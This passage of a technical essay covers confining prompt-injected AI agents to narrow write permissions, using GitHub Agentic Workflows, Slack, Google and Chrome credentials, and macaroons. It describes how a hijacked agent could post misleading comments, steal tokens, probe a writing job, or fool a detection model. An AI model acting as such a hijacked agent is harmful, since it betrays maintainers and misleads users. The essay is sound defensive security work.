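| Set an issue's type, or a custom field | 5 each | Triggering issue |
| Assign a milestone, a user or Copilot | 1 each | Triggering item |
| Link a sub-issue | 1 | Triggering issue, as the parent |
| Create an issue, discussion or pull request | 1 each | A new object |
| Edit or merge a pull request | 1 each | Triggering pull request |
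| Close a pull request | 10 | Triggering pull request |
| Write, answer or resolve review comments | 10 each | Triggering pull request |
| Submit a review | 1 | Triggering pull request |
| Request reviewers | 3 | Triggering pull request |
| Push to a pull request's branch | 1 | Triggering pull request |

The effect of a limit on how many pull requests a run may close depends on which ones it can target. If it can target only the pull request that triggered it, a limit of ten allows no more than a limit of one. With the target set to `"*"`, the same limit lets the run close ten different pull requests.

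The job counts each kind of operation separately and has no overall limit. If a run exceeds the limit for one kind, the specification has the job reject every request of that kind, including those within the limit, to avoid leaving a batch half done. An attacker who knows the limit will stay under it, so this rule is most likely to affect legitimate runs, such as one in which the agent asks for six labels in six separate requests and gets none.

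The meaning of the label limit has also changed. An older version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs* described `max` as the number of labels, with a default of three. It now means the number of requests, and a second setting, `max-labels`, limits the labels in each. An author who sets `max: 3` expecting three labels now allows thirty. The specification still gives the default as three, while the reference gives five. The documents also disagree about the default limit for closing pull requests, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives as one, not ten. Setting these limits explicitly is safer than relying on the defaults.

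Workflow authors can also limit the content of a write. A triage workflow in an Apache repository allows one comment and labels from a fixed list that includes "bug", "documentation" and "question". Agentic Workflows also accepts a list of blocked labels, which overrides the allowed list. The maintainers can use it to block the approval labels that would let a more powerful agent read issue 812.

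### Which branch a coding agent may push to

Code changes complicate the rule, because the branch that will hold them often doesn't exist when the event happens. Copilot cloud agent handles this with a naming rule. According to Microsoft, the agent can only create and push to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. It opens one pull request for each task, works only in the repository of the issue or pull request it was assigned, and can't modify pull requests it didn't create.

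Together, these limits make what the agent may write depend on where somebody invokes it. If a maintainer assigns it to issue 812, it starts a new branch. If somebody invokes it on a pull request that it opened earlier, it can push again, but on a colleague's pull request it can't push at all.

The prefix keeps the agent from writing to people's own branches, which hold most of what needs protecting. But it doesn't depend on the event that triggered the run, so if thirty Copilot tasks are open in a repository, each run can write to the branches of all thirty. A stricter rule would limit each run to one branch. A run started from an issue would get a new branch, and a run started from a pull request would get that pull request's branch.

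Agentic Workflows follows the second half of that rule by default, because its push operation targets the branch of the triggering pull request. If an author changes the target to `"*"` without adding a label or title filter, the run may push to any pull request in the repository. According to GitHub, the compiler warns the author about this, but the warning doesn't stop the workflow from running.

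Even a single branch contains a copy of the whole project, so both code-writing operations also check which files a change affects. By default, they reject changes to lists of software dependencies, agents' instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, and any top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. Without this check, a run confined to one branch could rewrite the next agent's instructions, and somebody might then merge them.

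### Parents, links and references

Some useful writes involve two items. Suppose issue 812 is part of a larger piece of work, and the agent should tick it off on the parent issue. The designer can also let the run write to the parent, as long as the rule for finding it uses the platform's own record of the relationship. The rule can't rely on a reference to "#40" in the text of issue 812, because the stranger wrote that text. The platform's record is also unsafe if strangers can create such links.

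The rule needs a limit on how far it follows links. Agentic Workflows can group up to 64 sub-issues under a parent, so a rule that adds the parent and all its sub-issues can turn one writable issue into 65. If the rule also follows the links from each of those, it may cover most of the repository.

An operation that joins two items needs a limit on both items. When the agent links a sub-issue, `target` controls only the parent, and the agent always chooses the child. Under the default, a hijacked run could attach issue 40 to issue 812, and readers of issue 40 would see that it now had a parent. Authors can require the child to have a certain label or title prefix. Permission to create an issue can also include a small write to an existing one, because the agent can name an existing issue as the new one's parent, and the specification has the job add an entry to that parent.

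An ordinary comment can also affect other issues. If a comment on issue 812 mentions #40, GitHub adds an entry to the timeline of issue 40. Maintainers often want this. A comment such as "This looks like a duplicate of #40" alerts the older issue's readers without giving the agent any permission on that issue, which answers much of the earlier objection that a triage agent needs to write on the original. If closing is enabled, the agent can also close issue 812 as a duplicate and have GitHub record which issue it duplicates.

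A hijacked run could also abuse references to issues. The specification caps a comment at 65,536 characters and limits user mentions and web links, but these limits don't cover issue references. A reference such as "#2999" takes six characters with its space, so one comment could reference all 3,000 open issues in 18,000 characters. Setting `allowed-github-references` to an empty list disables every reference in the agent's text. All references are allowed by default, and a repository with an open trigger should probably change that, even though it would lose the useful links to duplicates.

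### Objects the run creates

An event can't name an issue that doesn't exist yet. If the agent's job includes creating issues, the scope rule needs another term:

writable set = (what the installation allows ∩ the run's rights ∩ what the event names) ∪ what the run has created

The added term is usually low-risk because the new objects contain nobody else's work and the creation count limits how many there can be.

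The agent needs a way to refer to a new issue before GitHub has given it a number. In Agentic Workflows, the agent invents a temporary identifier, which is `aw_` followed by three to eight letters or digits. The job that creates the issue then replaces the identifier with the real number wherever the agent used it. The planning example in GitHub's guide allows six new issues, so an agent can create a parent called `aw_abc123` and five tasks under it in one run. Each identifier refers to exactly one object and expires when the run ends. It works much like a capability, because the agent can't use it to refer to anything that already existed, such as issue 40.

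For most operations on GitHub issues, though, the specification says that the job ignores temporary identifiers unless the target is `"*"`. An agent can therefore comment on an issue it has just created only under a setting that also lets it comment on the other 3,000 issues. The Azure DevOps version avoids this by skipping the target check for items created in the same run, on the grounds that the configuration has already limited their creation. On GitHub, an author can often avoid the problem by having the agent include labels and custom fields in the request that creates the issue.

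Permission over created objects may also outlast the run. Google Drive's `drive.file` scope limits an app to files that it created or that the user opened with it. This is far narrower than access to the whole Drive, but it is granted per app and user, not per run. After a year, an agent that creates ten documents a day can edit all 3,650 of them, and text in today's document could cause it to change any of the others.

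Agentic Workflows has a more limited form of lasting permission. It puts a hidden marker in everything a workflow creates, and an optional setting uses the marker to close up to ten of the workflow's older issues when a new one replaces them. This is useful for weekly reports. A stranger who copied the marker into their own issue could do little more than get that issue closed. A hijacked agent can't plant the marker in its output, because the software strips hidden comments from its text.

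### Adding text and replacing it

A bad edit to an issue can do much more harm than a bad comment, because a maintainer can delete the comment, but readers may not notice what the edit removed. This matters little for issue 812 when the stranger starts the run, because strangers can rewrite their own issues anyway. It matters more when a maintainer calls the agent on a long-standing issue whose opening text several people rely on. The limit on targets doesn't protect that text, because the issue is the triggering item.

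Agentic Workflows offers four modes for editing an issue's text: add to the end (the default), add to the beginning, replace everything, or replace one marked section. The agent's request can specify the mode, so a hijacked run can request full replacement wherever the workflow's author has enabled edits to the text. An agent that only needs to add information should have permission to comment but not to edit.

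Replacing text can also destroy work when there is no attacker. If a maintainer corrects an issue after the agent reads it, and the run then replaces the text with a version based on what it read, the correction is lost. Adding a paragraph to the end would preserve it. Replacing only a marked section is a reasonable compromise for a status summary that the agent has to keep current, because people can write outside that section.

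The operation for adding labels keeps existing ones, but the general edit operation can replace the whole list, so one request with an empty or shorter list could remove labels that maintainers had added by hand. In Agentic Workflows, the agent can rewrite an existing comment of its choice only if the comment's ID is on a list that the workflow's author configured. GitHub recommends filling that list from trusted data and not from the agent's output.

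### The worst case for issue 812

Suppose the maintainers allow one comment and three label requests with one label each, disable references to other issues, and allow no other writes. Suppose also that the stranger's text takes complete control of the run. The table compares the result under each target with what the agent could do if it held the repository-wide token itself.

| | Repository-wide token | `"*"` | `"triggering"` |
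|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | No set limit | 1, on any issue | 1, on issue 812 |
| Labels added | No set limit | 3, on any issues | 3, on issue 812 |
| Edits and closures | Any issue | None | None |
| Most issues one run can change | 3,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Hijacked runs needed to change all 3,000 | 1 | 750 | Impossible from the attacker's own issues |

Under `"*"`, the attacker can change four issues by commenting on one and labelling three others. If the maintainers instead allow all three labels in a single request, the labels must go on one issue, and a run can change only two issues. With the default of five requests, it can change six.

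The counts make it much harder to vandalise the whole repository. An attacker would need 750 successful runs, which at one success in a thousand attempts means opening about 750,000 issues. A cap of five runs per user would slow the attacker further. But most attackers have no reason to change every issue. Under `"*"`, a single success lets the attacker post a comment in the agent's name on the most widely read issue in the repository. The software's link filter allows GitHub addresses by default, so the comment could direct readers to a supposed fix in the attacker's own repository.

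Under `"triggering"`, the same comment appears on issue 812, where the stranger could have posted it themselves. The attack gains them the credibility of the agent's name and up to three labels. A "security" or "urgent" label may be enough to bring a maintainer to the page, so the maintainers should still choose the allowed labels carefully.

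## Credentials that arrive with the event

GitHub gives the triage agent a token for the whole repository, so other software has to make sure that a run writes only to issue 812. Some platforms instead put a narrow credential in the event record. The credential identifies the item, so the agent doesn't need to name it and can't name a different one. Slack, Gmail, Google Calendar and Chrome have features that work roughly like this, though they differ in how much they limit.

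### Slack's reply address

Suppose the maintainers also run an app in Slack, a workplace chat service. The app posts a summary of issue 812 in a channel called #support, with a button marked "Suggest a reply". Slack handles a press of that button as follows:

1. An engineer presses the button. Slack sends the app a record of who pressed it and where, along with a `response_url`, a web address that is unique to this press.
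2. The app acknowledges the record within three seconds, or Slack shows the engineer an error. The app then starts the agent.
3. The agent writes its reply, and the app sends the text to the response URL. The request needs neither a channel name nor a token.
4. Slack posts the reply in #support. The URL accepts up to five replies within 30 minutes.

This is close to Hardy's idea of a capability, because the URL both identifies the place and carries the permission to post there. By default only the engineer sees the reply, but the app can show it to the whole channel. It can also use the URL to replace or delete the message that contained the button. A hijacked run with no other credential could therefore post five misleading messages in #support and remove the summary, but it couldn't post in any other channel. The app can reply in a particular thread by giving the thread's ID. Slack doesn't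 document any rule that this must be the thread where the engineer pressed the button, so a designer should assume that the URL covers the whole channel.

The response URL bypasses the channel's posting permissions, so in that respect it lets the app do more than its normal rights allow. The scope rule in the previous section allowed only what the installation, the invoker and the event all permit, but with a response URL the button press is enough. In an announcements channel where only managers can post but anyone can press a button, an employee may be able to make the app post to everyone. The app should check who pressed the button before it makes a reply public.

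Slack also issues a `trigger_id`, a credential that lets an app open a form on the user's screen. It works once and expires after three seconds. A model may need longer than that to decide anything, so ordinary code has to open the form before the agent starts. Submitting the form can produce a new response URL.

### Slack's search token

When somebody mentions a Slack app in a channel or sends it a direct message, the event includes an `action_token`. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, the app needs this token to search the workspace with its bot token, the standing credential for the app's own account. The technical reference, *assistant.search.context method*, lists an error for invalid action tokens. Because the action token comes from something a user did, an app that nobody has ever contacted can't start searching by itself.

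The agent writes its own search query, and the action token doesn't specify what it may search for. The query can cover messages, files, channels and people across the workspace, although Slack limits the results according to the type of channel the request came from. The token therefore controls when an agent may search more than where. Even that control is uncertain. Slack doesn't state a lifetime or maximum number of uses for the token, so a designer can't assume that last week's token has stopped working. The firmest published limits are on speed. Slack limits each user to about ten search requests a minute, with short bursts above that, and returns at most 20 results per request, or about 200 results a minute.

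An app can also read without an action token. It doesn't need one to search with a user's own token. Slack's *Context management*, a guide for agent developers, recommends following a search by fetching whole threads or channel histories through other calls, which don't take an action token. An app with standing permission to read a channel's history can do so whether or not anybody has mentioned the app.

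### The open email or calendar event

Gmail and Google Calendar support add-ons, small programs that run in a panel beside an email or a calendar event. A Gmail add-on can ask for access to every message in the mailbox or only to the open message. Google's *Scopes* describes the narrower option. The developer declares a permission such as "read the current message", and the user approves it once. Then, whenever the user opens a message with the add-on, Google sends the add-on an event record containing the message's ID and a short-lived access token. The add-on must present this token to read the message, and the token doesn't work for other messages.

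This avoids a weakness that Miller and colleagues found in fixed scopes, which can't single out an object created later. The user approves access to "the current message", and each event determines which message that is.

There are several versions of the permission. One covers only details such as the subject and recipients. Another gives access to the message's text after the user does something, such as choosing a menu item. A third also covers the other messages in the open thread, which may have different authors. A separate permission lets the add-on create drafts and replies but not send them. A hijacked run could still use it to write a misleading reply.

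A Google Calendar add-on can get permission to edit the open event. The developer has to request that permission and turn on write access in the add-on's settings. An agent with only this permission could change the meeting the user is looking at but not the user's other meetings. Google has similar permissions for the open document, spreadsheet or presentation.

### The active browser tab

A Chrome extension that needs to read or change web pages can request standing access to every site, or it can request `activeTab`, which Google describes as temporary access to the current tab. The user grants this access by clicking the extension's button, choosing its menu item, using its keyboard shortcut or accepting its suggestion in the address bar. The extension can then see the tab's address and title, and can run code in the page if it also has Chrome's scripting permission. Access ends when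 the user closes the tab or goes to another site.

The `activeTab` permission applies to a whole site, not a single page. In Google's example, an extension invoked on example.com keeps its access when the user moves to example.com/foo but loses it when they go to chromium.org. Suppose an engineer opens issue 812 in the browser and clicks an agent extension. The extension keeps its access if the engineer then opens issue 40 in the same tab, because both pages are on github.com. The engineer is logged in, so code running in the page can press any button the engineer could. `activeTab` keeps a hijacked run away from the engineer's bank and email in other tabs, but it does very little to protect the other 2,999 issues.

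`activeTab` access is still much safer than standing access. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser stores ordinary permissions and remembers that the user once approved them. If an extension gives up an optional permission and later asks for it again, Chrome restores it without asking the user. Chrome never stores `activeTab` access, so an attacker who takes over the extension has to wait for the user's next click.

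### Comparing the credentials

| Credential | Object | Operations | Uses | Lifetime | Can the holder pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack response URL | The conversation where the user acted | Post messages, and replace or delete the message the user acted on | 5 | 30 minutes | Yes, anyone who has the URL can use it |
| Slack action token | No particular object | Search, with no writing | No stated limit, apart from the rate | Not stated | Only to someone who also has a suitable bot token |
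| Gmail message token | The open message and, with one permission, its thread | Read, or create drafts and replies | No stated limit | Short, with no figure given | Only to a program that also has the user's approval |
| Calendar current-event access | The open event | Read or edit | No stated limit | Not stated | Google describes no separate token to pass on |
| Chrome `activeTab` | One tab, while it stays on the same site | Read and change the page, and intercept its network requests | No limit | Until the user leaves the site or closes the tab | No, because the browser keeps the record |

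The response URL is the easiest of these credentials to steal, because anyone who has it can post. Anyone who has a Slack webhook URL, which is a longer-lasting address for posting to a channel, can also post. GitLab's *Exposure of confidential secret or token Slack webhook*, a page on security scanning, treats a leaked webhook URL as an exposed credential. The app should therefore keep the response URL out of the model's prompt, as a broker does with its token.

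Losing the action token or the Gmail token is less risky because each works only with a second credential. With `activeTab` there is nothing to copy, but an extension can still carry out instructions from an outside server in the tab. A rule against passing on the permission therefore doesn't stop someone else from using it through the extension.

### The user's gesture as permission

Most of these credentials depend on a user action that both selects an object and grants access to it. The early file pickers from the first section worked this way. Two experimental desktop systems, CapDesk and Polaris, started each program with very few permissions and used the picker to add access to one file at a time. Users had to choose the file anyway, so they didn't have to make a separate security decision. Apple's Mac OS X Lion and Microsoft's Windows 8 later adopted the same approach.

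*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the principle to cameras, location, contacts and other things that belong to the user. At the time, Android asked users to approve a list of permissions when they installed an app, and the app kept those permissions permanently. Apple's phones asked when an app first requested access. Users paid little attention to the lists and learned to dismiss the questions.

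The paper's design replaces both with buttons that an app can place on its screen but that the operating system controls. When the user presses a camera button, a trusted component takes one picture and gives it to the app. The app never gets access to the camera, so it can't wait and take a picture later. The system also has to make sure the user meant to press the button. It turns the button on only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and it doesn't let apps imitate a click.

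To see how often apps need more than this, the paper examines 100 popular Android apps and finds 143 cases of access to such resources. In 62 percent of them, the app needed access only in direct response to something the user did. The paper concludes that with scheduled access and some redesign, only five of the apps would need permanent access. Android gave permanent access to every app that asked for it.

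The apps that still needed permanent access are the most like the triage agent. Some of them reacted to incoming text messages, which arrive without the user pressing anything. Issue 812 likewise arrives without a maintainer pressing anything. A stranger clicks a button to open it, but has no right to add labels and so can't grant that right to the agent. The scheduled access in Roesner and colleagues' design is a closer match, because the user sets a condition in advance and the system grants access whenever it is met. The maintainers could approve a rule once, such as "when an issue opens, the agent may label that issue", and GitHub could then create a credential for each new issue, though it doesn't currently do so.

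A genuine user gesture limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it doesn't protect the agent from being hijacked by what it reads. Roesner and colleagues reviewed 70 known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox that affected users' resources, and judged that their design would prevent 61 of them. Eight of the 70 involved content that attacked an application after the user had moved it there, for example by pasting. The design would have prevented only one of those eight, though Roesner and colleagues had excluded hostile content from the threats they meant to address. These eight cases are the most like prompt injection, in which the user deliberately opens an email and its text then takes control of the agent.

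### A wide token beside the narrow one

In practice, an app that receives a response URL usually also has a bot token with the `chat:write` permission, which lets it post in other channels. *Permission Scopes*, by Slack's owner Salesforce, notes that a bot can post only in channels where it is a member, but a useful bot may belong to many. Suppose the maintainers' app belongs to 60 channels and the agent can use both credentials. Its writable set is then all 60 channels, without the response URL's limit of five messages.

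A run can do anything that any of its credentials allows, so adding a narrow credential never reduces what the run can do. The response URL limits the agent only if the agent can't access the bot token.

Slack's own instructions lead developers to use the bot token. *Developing an agent* recommends either posting a complete message or streaming the text as the model writes it, and in both cases the code names the channel in the request. There are good reasons for this. A mention in a channel doesn't come with a response URL, so an agent that starts that way has no narrow credential for its reply. Long tasks may also outlast the URL's 30 minutes, and an agent that keeps updating a progress message could soon use up its five replies. For a mention, Slack supplies a special token for searching, but the agent has to write with its standing rights.

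Those rights can be extensive. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, responds to mentions in Slack, and its Slack configuration requests 23 permissions for its bot, including posting messages, adding files, pinning items and adding reactions. Mentioning the agent in one thread starts a run whose credentials cover far more than that thread.

The same thing can happen on the other platforms. Google's Apps Script, which runs many add-ons, determines an add-on's permissions by scanning its code, and by default it may assign full access to the user's Gmail account. Google requires developers to replace that with narrower permissions before publishing an add-on, but a company's internal add-on may keep full access. In Chrome, an extension that has standing access to all sites gains almost nothing by also requesting `activeTab`.

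A designer can get the benefit of a narrow credential by putting a broker in front of the wide one. The broker takes the channel and thread from Slack's record, and the agent supplies only the text of the reply. Bolt, Slack's library for building apps, has a similar function called `say`, which posts in the current conversation without requiring the developer to name a channel. But `say` uses the bot token, so it restricts the agent only if the agent can't run its own code or read the token from memory or a file.

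### Narrowing a token with macaroons

A platform could also issue a broad token that its holder can narrow. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes such a token. Whoever holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Nobody who receives the restricted version can remove the caveats.

The method relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone who has the key can check a code by recalculating it from the message. Someone without the key can't produce the right code for a new message or work out the key from the codes they have seen.

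Suppose GitHub used macaroons. The token for issue 812 would work like this:

1. GitHub has a secret root key, K. It picks a random identifier, n, and calculates S₀ = HMAC(K, n). The token consists of n and S₀, and it allows writes to any issue in the repository.
2. When issue 812 opens, a trusted component adds the caveat "issue = 812". It uses S₀ as the key and calculates S₁ = HMAC(S₀, "issue = 812").
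3. The component gives the agent a new token that consists of n, the caveat and S₁. This token doesn't contain S₀.
4. The agent asks to label issue 812 and sends its token with the request. GitHub uses n to find K, calculates S₀ and then S₁, and checks that the result matches the S₁ in the token. It then checks that the request really is for issue 812.

The component can add more caveats in the same way, each time using the latest code as the key. For the triage agent, it might add "operation is comment or add label" and an expiry time, which would give S₂ = HMAC(S₁, "operation is comment or add label") and S₃ = HMAC(S₂, "time before 14:30"). The agent would receive all three caveats but only the last code, S₃.

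Now suppose that hostile text takes control of the agent while it holds the token with one caveat, and that the attacker wants to close issue 40. There are four obvious things to try:

- **Delete the caveat and keep S₁.** GitHub sees a token with no caveats and expects the code S₀. It finds S₁ and refuses the request.
- **Delete the caveat and supply S₀.** The agent doesn't have S₀. That value was the key used to make S₁, and HMAC doesn't reveal its key. Calculating S₀ from the beginning would require K, which only GitHub has.
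- **Change the caveat to "issue = 40".** GitHub now expects HMAC(S₀, "issue = 40"). The agent can't calculate this without S₀ either.
- **Add a second caveat, "issue = 40".** The agent can do this, because it has S₁ and can use it as the next key. But GitHub requires every caveat to be true, and no request can be for issue 812 and issue 40 at once. The new token is valid but useless.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally analyzes the method. Making a restricted copy doesn't cancel the original token, though, so the cryptography doesn't help if the agent can find the original. The component therefore has to keep S₀, like the bot token, out of the agent's reach.

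If a token's only caveat is "issue = 812" and GitHub later introduces a new way to change issues, the token may allow it. Birgisson and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a storage service adds a delete operation after issuing tokens with no caveat about operations. They suggest refusing the new operation unless a token explicitly allows it. For linking a sub-issue, the caveat also has to specify whether it applies to the parent, the child or both.

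A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the trusted component could add the condition "this run is still active" and make the system that manages the runs responsible for confirming it. The component would generate a new random key and encrypt one copy, together with the condition, for the run manager. It would encrypt a second copy for GitHub with the token's current code, which GitHub can always recalculate. While the run is active, the run manager uses the key to sign a short-lived confirmation, itself a macaroon, which the agent attaches to its requests. GitHub checks the confirmation with its own copy of the key, so it doesn't need a direct connection to the run manager. When the run ends, the manager stops issuing confirmations and the token soon becomes useless.

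All of this takes very little computing time. In the paper's Python tests, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and checking a token took about 96, so a system could easily make a separate token for every run.

The main drawback of macaroons is that the issuing service has to support them. Only that service can check them, because the check needs the root key, which could also be used to create unrestricted tokens. A developer can't add "issue = 812" to an ordinary GitHub or Slack token and expect the platform to enforce it. Birgisson and colleagues proposed building macaroons into OAuth, which many websites use to give apps access to an account. But a decade later, in a talk on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to adopt them. Anyone who copies a macaroon can also use it, unless a caveat ties it to something they lack, such as a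 key held by the client.

A designer can still use macaroons between the agent and a broker. The broker keeps the GitHub token and gives each run a macaroon limited to the issue that triggered it. For a single broker, a list of active runs and the issue each may change is simpler. Macaroons are more useful when several servers share the broker's work, because each server can check a token without looking up the run. To enforce a limit such as "one comment", the broker still has to count comments, because a copy of the token is the same after the first comment as before it.

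## A read-only agent and a separate job that writes

GitHub has nothing like Slack's response URL, so GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a broker to confine the triage agent to issue 812. The agent has read-only permission. It submits each write as a request, and a separate job with a write token checks the request and carries it out.

GitHub Actions, the underlying automation service, divides a workflow into jobs and gives each job its own token. Everything in a job normally shares the same secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the security design, warns that a hijacked agent with shell access could find credentials in configuration files, process data and logs, then publish them in an issue. Moving the write token to another job keeps it out of those places.

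### One comment from request to publication

Suppose the agent wants to ask the stranger which version of the software crashed. Before any of this happens, a compiler has turned the maintainers' settings into a GitHub workflow file with the limits written into it. In Apache's compiled triage workflow, the limits on comments and labels fit on one line of data. The compiler also stores a hash of the settings, a short code calculated from them, so that the software can detect later tampering. The comment then goes through these steps:

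1. The stranger opens issue 812, and GitHub starts the agent's job with a read-only token.
2. The agent calls a tool named `add_comment` with the text of its question. The call goes to a recorder, a small server with no permission to post comments.
3. The recorder checks that the request has the right fields, and that the text contains no more than 10 user mentions and 50 links. If a check fails, the recorder returns an error that states the limit, so the agent can correct the comment and try again.
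4. The recorder adds the request to a file as one line of structured data and returns a success message. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
5. The agent finishes. Its job uploads the file as an artifact, which GitHub stores with the record of the run.
6. A detection job downloads the artifact, and a model examines it for signs of an attack.
7. The writing job downloads the artifact. It discards any undeclared fields, repeats the recorder's checks, counts the comments, cleans the text and takes the number 812 from the event record.
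8. The writing job posts the comment with a footer that links to the run.

Many repositories have bots that obey commands in comments. As part of the cleaning, the job therefore puts a backslash in front of a command such as "/close" when a comment starts with one.

The agent has stopped by the time the comment appears, so it can't read the result or react to a failure. This is awkward for a comment such as "I've labelled this as a bug", which is false if the labelling fails. GitHub lets the agent mark one request as dependent on another, so the job posts the comment only if the labelling succeeds. If a later request fails, the job doesn't undo the earlier ones. The design also takes longer than a direct write, because every run needs at least one extra job.

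### What each requirement prevents

GitHub's specification for this system requires the agent's job to have no write permission on GitHub. Otherwise, a hijacked agent that can run commands could skip the recorder and change issue 40 directly. A script checks compiled workflows for violations. The writing job also looks up which users a comment may mention, because the agent's job must not receive the credential for that lookup.

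"Read-only" refers to GitHub, however. An author can add the `id-token: write` permission, which lets a workflow request a short-lived token for an outside cloud service. The cloud account's own rules determine what that token can change. A reviewer who sees this permission should check whether the agent can obtain the token, because the agent might be able to alter a database with it even if it can't label an issue on GitHub.

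The specification requires the agent to pass requests to the writing job as an artifact, not through environment variables, network connections or shared folders. A live connection would let a hijacked agent probe the writing job while that job held its token. An artifact is a finished file that investigators can read afterwards.

An artifact doesn't prove that the recorder wrote every line. In the May version of GitHub's specification, the recorder ran in the same container as the agent, so a hijacked agent might have been able to edit the file before the upload. The recorder now has its own container. The writing job also repeats the checks, so a forged line should achieve no more than a genuine request would.

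Each writing job may hold only the permissions its operations need. A job that creates issues, for example, has no permission to change pull requests, so a flaw in it can't alter them. In July, GitHub stopped giving 34 operations permission to read the repository's files, which they didn't need. It also let authors give an operation its own GitHub App, whose token carries only that operation's permissions. But the job that comments on issue 812 still needs `issues: write`, which also allows it to close issue 40.

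The agent must also have no way to get the writing job's credentials, including through prompts, logs and error messages. This rule is meant to prevent the kind of token theft that RyotaK found in Claude Code Action. The rule also covers credentials for outside services such as Jira, and forbids using one service's credential in place of another's.

For supported agents, a separate proxy holds the model's API key. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, designers shouldn't rely on the proxy to tell the agent apart from other code in its container. A hijacked agent might therefore run up a bill for model use without seeing the key.

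The specification has another rule for an optional feature called steering, in which the workflow opens a new issue for each run so users can post instructions while the agent works. If the run fails, a later job turns that issue into a failure report. The issue number must come from the trusted job that opened the issue, never from the agent or a comment. The later job also checks that the number belongs to an open issue in the repository, but issue 40 would pass that check too, so the protection comes from accepting the number only from the trusted job.

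### A second model and a preview

The detection job runs by default whenever a workflow can write. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that a model reads the agent's requests, any code changes and the workflow's own prompt. The model then outputs true or false for each of three threats, which are prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If any result is true, or the check itself fails, the run stops before the writing job starts.

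The detector reads text that a hijacked agent may have written, so an attacker can try to hijack the detector too. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent may also mislead the detector. But the detector can't write anything, so the most an attacker can gain is a passing verdict, and the writing job still applies its rules after that. Detection is useful for judging content, which fixed rules do badly, but the argument that a run can write only to issue 812 shouldn't rely on it.

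When the detector reports a threat, a more lenient warning mode still lets the job publish a comment with a prominent caution, but not apply labels or close issues. Instead of pushing to an existing pull request, the job opens a new one. This division makes sense because readers can judge a comment that carries a warning, but a label has no room for one.

Authors can add their own scanners or use them instead of the model. GitHub's page gives an example with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe". The example's code accepts any answer that contains "safe", which includes "unsafe", so the scanner never blocks anything.

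For trials, authors can use a preview mode, in which the writing job shows the full text of each comment and the details of every other change it would have made, but writes nothing. Authors can set the mode for each operation, so the triage agent could apply labels while its comments remain previews. Previewing a Jira change doesn't require a Jira credential.

Preview mode does not replace approval, because GitHub tells users to inspect the previews and then turn the mode off. The job then publishes without waiting for approval and, depending on the settings, can merge a pull request automatically.

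### The writing job as a deputy

The writing job is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has the maintainers' permission to write to every issue, and it acts on requests from an agent that a stranger may control. Only the job's own code limits the agent's writes to issue 812.

That code is easier to trust than the agent because it doesn't follow instructions in the text it handles. A claim that the maintainers want all security issues closed may sway a model, but the writing job treats it as text to clean and post. The job reads a few named fields and, under the default `target` setting, ignores any issue number among them, so an attacker cannot choose another issue. Developers can test the code because it gives the same result for the same input. They can also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas they can't patch a model's weakness to prompt injection as cleanly.

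This argument works best for a system with few operations. A comment needs little checking, but GitHub's reference now lists 53 built-in operations, not counting those that only report on a run. Authors can also add custom jobs, which receive the agent's output and run the author's code, so the author has to write the check that confines the job to the triggering item.

The specification also changes quickly, with 23 new versions between 19 May and 1 October. It sets out a common sequence of checks on fields, counts, text, links, the repository and references to new items. That sequence has no step for deciding which issue in the repository a request may change. Each operation's own code has to enforce that rule, and several recent revisions deal with gaps in it or near it:

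- In August, GitHub stopped accepting the ID of an existing comment from the agent by default. Such an ID can point to a comment on any issue, so a check on the issue number alone wouldn't confine it. GitHub then restored the option for workflows that list the permitted IDs.
- In September, GitHub specified that operations that add labels, remove labels or edit issues must take their default target from the event. The May version described the issue number in a comment request as "auto-resolved from context if omitted", which left unclear what happened when the agent supplied one.
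- In October, GitHub ruled that when a request to close an issue fails on a route that includes review, the job must not fall back on an older route that skips it. The job may still use the older route if the newer one is unavailable.

The revision notes suggest that a checker with this many operations is hard to get right, as Tymshare's engineers found when their rules for opening a file kept growing. The notes mention no attacks, though, and a new rule in a specification doesn't prove that the software was previously getting it wrong. GitHub now requires tests of the target rule and a final comparison before each write, which stops the job if the item it is about to change isn't the authorised one. Having one shared function choose the target for every operation would be safer still, because new operations would inherit the rule.

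Code changes are harder to check than comments because the trusted software has to read more than a few named fields. To push a change, it must find the right folder in a workspace the agent can write to. A hijacked agent could plant a folder whose Git settings name another repository or contain commands that Git would run in a process holding GitHub's token.

GitHub added this threat to the specification in September. The software now consults a fixed list of folders before it searches, reads the settings without running commands, and checks the repository against the author's list before pushing. GitHub admits that a planted folder can still substitute the agent's content in a push to a permitted repository. In this part of the specification, the server that receives the agent's requests holds a GitHub token, although the main diagram shows that server with no access to GitHub. The separation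 between agent and token therefore looks weaker for code than for comments.

The damage from a bug depends on which check fails. If the labelling code wrongly accepted the agent's issue number, the earlier limit of three labels would let a hijacked run label three other issues, but it still couldn't close them or use a forbidden label. If a bug instead let the attacker run commands in the writing job, they would have its token and could reach all 3,000 issues. Either bug is also more reliable for an attacker than prompt injection. Injected text may work once in a thousand attempts, while the bug works every time the agent submits the right request.

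### Risks that GitHub's documents admit

The specification lists what each group of safeguards leaves uncovered. Besides the planted folders, it describes a risk from caches that runs with different trust levels share. The other entries are these:

| Threat | What GitHub says remains possible |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The agent can write plausible but inappropriate text within its limits |
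| Tampering with the settings | Someone who takes over the repository can rewrite the workflow |
| Leaked secrets | Scanners can miss disguised secrets and unfamiliar formats |
| Overuse of resources | A run can still consume a lot within its limits |
| Writes to other repositories | A mistake in the list of allowed repositories can let in the wrong one |
| Private data in public places | Outside strict mode, an author can turn off the protection, and anyone who can read the repository can read its public logs |

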